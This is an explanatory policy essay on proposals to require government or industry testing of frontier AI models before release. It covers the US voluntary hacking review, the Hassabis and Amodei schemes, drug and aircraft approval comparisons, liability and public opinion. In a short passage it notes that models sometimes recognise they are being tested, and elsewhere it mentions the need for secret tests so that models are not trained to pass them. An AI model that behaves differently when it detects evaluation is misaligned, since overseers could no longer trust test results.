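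### The voluntary American test

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a federal review of models that are good at hacking. Officials develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or clearance before release.

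Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the order. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The review also covers only cybersecurity, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

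The White House finished the detailed framework by its deadline at the start of August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. But it didn't publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) still couldn't tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing those models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*).

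Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, had made the same argument in June in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. By then the government had made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and reportedly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. Ball said nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to do to get a release accepted, and he predicted that the officials would refuse every request until they had a standard.

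That prediction was too pessimistic, since Fable 5 returned on 1 July and GPT-5.6 later had a wider release. But Ball was right that a voluntary review can work like a compulsory one if companies fear the consequences of refusing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could still miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow, or if 30 days isn't long enough.

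### Two proposals for compulsory testing

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a body for AI like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a federal agency supervises it. According to Lawfare, one of its contributors proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June.

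In July, Hassabis set out his proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. At first, developers would voluntarily share their frontier models with a testing body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

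Amodei's scheme, which he published in June and extended in November, starts from a legal power to block releases.

| | Hassabis | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An industry-funded body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | A government agency or private testers it licenses |
| Which models | Those that score high enough on the body's tests | Those above a computing limit, from companies above a size limit |
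| Main dangers | Hacking, biology, deception and other high-risk areas | Hacking, biology, loss of control and automated AI research |
| When testing becomes compulsory | After the tests have proved reliable | When the law takes effect |
| A model that fails | Can't enter the US market, once testing is compulsory | The government can block or reverse its release |

Amodei's limits come from the framework Anthropic published with his June essay. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in EU law. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach that number in about 12 days. The rules would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

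These limits are easy to check, but they could miss a dangerous model. A company with $300 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would be exempt, whatever its model could do. Dangerous models will also probably need less computing power as training methods improve. Anthropic therefore proposes to review the limits at least once a year and eventually replace the computing limit with tests of what a model can do, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Hassabis would measure ability from the start, which is better in principle, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it.

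Amodei and Hassabis differ most on who should make the final decision on a release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block releases from the first day, although Anthropic's framework says lawmakers could begin with a lighter approach. Hassabis would let the industry body build its authority first. But his essay doesn't say who would decide when the tests were reliable enough to be compulsory, and companies that disliked the results would have a reason to keep saying the tests weren't reliable enough.

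OpenAI also published a plan in June, under which outside evaluators couldn't block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as a sharp difference from Anthropic's plan.

Demis Hassabis said he hoped to have his proposed AI watchdog working before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Days after his essay, the White House was reportedly reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The FINRA model could work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, but the form of the institution "was never the hard part". In early December, officials were setting dates under the voluntary White House Accord, including a 31 December deadline for companies to hire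 an outside auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### What drug approval achieves

People who want AI models to require approval before release often compare them with medicines. A column in the Observer, *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), argues that AI laboratories should be free to experiment, as drug laboratories are, but should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it widely.

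Thalidomide is the best-known example of what drug approval can do. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women around 1960, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) repeatedly told the manufacturer that its evidence was incomplete, and the drug never went on general sale there. She didn't have to prove that it was dangerous. At that time a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so without her objections thalidomide could have gone on sale. A 30-day AI review would also need a rule for what happens if the testers haven't finished, and Hassabis's essay doesn't contain one.

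*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws on the example of the FDA to recommend approval at several points in an AI model's development. Developers would have to prove that the model is safe and pay fees towards the regulator's work. The paper also recommends that regulators have access to the developer's information and keep watching the model after release. This broader oversight would deal with some of the problems of testing a finished model once, in the few weeks before launch.

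Requiring approval also forces companies to produce evidence. A drug company runs expensive trials largely because it can't sell the drug without them. If AI developers needed similar evidence to release a model, they would have a commercial reason to pay for better tests. A disclosure law gives them less reason, because a company can comply by reporting that it did very little testing.

Requiring approval would delay releases. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European system, and he wants regulators to speed this up as AI helps scientists discover more drugs. He thinks too much caution is a bigger problem than too little in regulating new medicines, and the reverse for frontier models. These views are consistent if he is right that AI could do much more damage than a single bad drug. But they mean he is recommending that regulators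 have the FDA's power to block a release and use it faster than the FDA usually does.

### Where the comparison fails

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell compared AI regulation with FDA approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as requiring a minimum amount of experimentation and making a government licence depend on the results. They identify four ways frontier AI is a poor fit for this approach.

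- It is hard to say what the product is. A pill has the same ingredients each time, but a model can change with new training, instructions or tools, and each version could need a new licence.
- Regulators don't know all the possible harms, let alone their probabilities. A drug trial can count heart attacks, but nobody has a full list of what to count for AI.
- Harm can spread. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, while someone who misuses a model can hurt people who have never touched it.
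- Many organisations share the work. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it, so the company that applies for the licence may not control the final product.

A check before release is more valuable when a model can harm people who don't use it, but it is also harder to design, because a trial among users won't measure harm to everyone else. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation may help governments solve some of the problems with requiring approval.

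The two products also change at very different speeds. If a developer replaces its main model every three months, a 30-day review takes up a third of the model's working life, and an eight-year review would be unworkable because it would outlast the model by years.

Aircraft are a better comparison in some respects, since engineers can test parts separately and most passengers have no way to judge the result. But aviation regulators rely on decades of accident records and well-understood physics. Even with these advantages, approval can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in 2017 after letting Boeing's staff do much of the checking. Flight-control software that could act on a single faulty sensor then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and US airlines couldn't carry passengers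 on it for about 20 months.

Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX without catching its fault, but they prevented further crashes by grounding the fleet. The FAA was among the last major regulators to act, so it helped that other countries could decide for themselves. Powers to withdraw a product after release, held separately by each country, are also useful for hosted AI models. They help little with open-weight models, because people can keep running copies they have already downloaded.

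### Delay and lost benefits

The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against slow approval in 1973. He estimated that a stricter American drug law, passed after the thalidomide disaster, had more than halved the number of new drugs without noticeably reducing the share that didn't work. Officials may not notice when patients die because a drug doesn't exist yet, since those patients can't complain to the regulator.

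Economists have argued since about how much of the decline the law caused. For AI, a 30-day review would cause a much smaller loss than an eight-year one. The bigger danger is that models would have to queue for review. If five companies each release four frontier models a year, and each review takes 30 days, the regulator has 600 days of reviewing to do every year. It would need at least two teams, and more if several companies finished models at once. If a government passes an approval law without paying for enough testers, a month's delay could become half a year.

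### Tests too weak for a yes or no

Amodei's 2023 objection to early legislation still has some force, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and thorough studies of biological risk take months. A licence might give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies. thezvi, who supports Amodei's testing proposal, points out that the big laboratories already test their models and use outside testers, and worries that the tests and audits would have no real consequences even if they were compulsory.

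But a developer that decides for itself relies on the same weak tests, so removing the regulator only changes who decides when the results are unclear.

Weak tests are a stronger argument against certifying models as safe than against blocking dangerous ones. Suppose a test finds a dangerous ability in 80% of the models that have it, and never finds it in a model that doesn't. Failing the test would be an excellent reason to block a model, but passing wouldn't prove that a model was safe. A regulator could sensibly use this test to block the models that fail, without certifying the rest. The power Amodei proposes, to block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, could work this way. Hassabis's plan, once compulsory, would come closer to certification, because every frontier model would have to pass.

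### Small companies

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google Brain, argued in 2023 that burdensome licences wouldn't make AI safer and would suit large companies that didn't want to compete with open-source software. If a review cost $20 million, it would take up 4% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion.

Anthropic and Hassabis both try to address this in their proposals. Anthropic's size limits leave out most small companies, and Hassabis exempts models below the frontier, which would cover most start-ups and universities. He also wants open-source representatives on the body's board. The exemptions would not protect a start-up that catches up with the leaders, the kind of competitor they have most reason to fear. A government could pay for a new company's first review, or charge fees in proportion to revenue.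 It would also have to stop the largest contributors from writing the tests, which is harder in an industry-funded body than in a government agency.

### Political abuse

Ball, who agrees that the dangers are serious, has the best evidence for this objection because he worked in the administration he criticises. According to Hyperdimensional, senior officials fired a new head of CAISI, the American testing institute, within days of his appointment, and its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Claude Mythos Preview. A president with the power to block releases could use it against a company he disliked, or let a friendly company's model through, and outsiders couldn't easily detect this if the tests were secret.

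Amodei proposes several protections. Officials could block a model only because of the four listed risks and, as Stanton reports, would have to follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Under the existing order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. As a further protection, the Federation of American Scientists suggests in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments. The Defense Department funds these centres and developers don't, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

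It also wants published criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access, so that outsiders can judge whether the choice was fair.

Politics has influenced these decisions even without an approval law. The government suspended Fable 5 without giving Anthropic its reasons in writing, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a private request. An approval law could make it harder for officials to abuse their power than it is now if it required written reasons, a deadline and a right to appeal to a court, but a vague law could make it easier.

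### Foreign and open models

In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance argued that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". If American companies have to wait for approval and Chinese companies don't, the requirement may change who builds the most capable models without making anyone safer.

China's approval rules weaken this argument only a little. Its developers need the authorities' approval to release a public chatbot at home, but the rules mostly control chatbots' output and don't stop a company from training a dangerous model or selling it abroad. Hassabis would apply his tests to every frontier model on the American market, including foreign and open ones. The United States could enforce that against companies that host models or sell access to them, but it couldn't stop a criminal from downloading weights published elsewhere.

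According to Stanton, besides limiting chip exports, Amodei would block China's remote access to data centres and protect American models from theft and from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The Observer reports that China already suspects American calls for a slowdown are meant to hold it back, so these measures could make an international agreement harder to reach.

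An approval law would therefore do the least to control open foreign models. It would still cover the American companies that build most of the leading models, and it would have the most effect when their foreign rivals are well behind.

### Lawsuits instead of licences

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil makes a detailed case for relying more on liability. He proposes holding developers strictly liable for certain harms, meaning they pay even if they were careful. Because no company could pay for a catastrophe, he proposes charging developers much more for small accidents that could have become one.

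Suppose one in every 1,000 accidents of some type becomes a catastrophe that causes $100 billion in damage. A court could add $100 million to the damages for each ordinary accident, so that the developer would pay for the risk of catastrophe in advance. Another proposal is compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check a developer's precautions before release. The advantage is that officials don't need to know which tests matter, because a company that finds a cheaper way to prevent harm keeps the savings.

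This use of liability works only if smaller accidents happen before the large one, someone traces them to the model, and a court can estimate the one-in-1,000 chance. But the first serious misuse of a model for biology might itself be the catastrophe. Liability is more promising for frequent, traceable harms than for a single disaster.

Amodei wants liability alongside testing, but in a milder form than Weil's. In the passage that thezvi quotes, companies would pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". Keeping companies liable after approval matters because they would otherwise have less reason to fix dangers that the regulator had missed.

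### Public opinion and Congress

Polls find broad support for safety rules, but their questions rarely describe an approval law. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked Americans whether the government should prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules and 9% chose developing AI quickly. In the same survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted the companies themselves to do it. People could choose more than one.

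In a 2025 British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% of respondents said it was important for government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public.

The Gallup question is more informative because it includes a drawback, though "more slowly" is vague. The British question includes none and is worded as if someone had already established the risk. Neither survey covered whether people would accept a month's wait for a better model, or whether they would trust the current government to decide. Both predate the break-ins and suspensions of 2026, which may have shifted opinion in either direction.

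American politicians will soon have to decide how far to act on this support. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that Trump's administration would veto any such regulation, and that Democrats would need enough Republican votes to override the veto, which takes two-thirds of each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful. She thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may now be willing to work on a safety bill.
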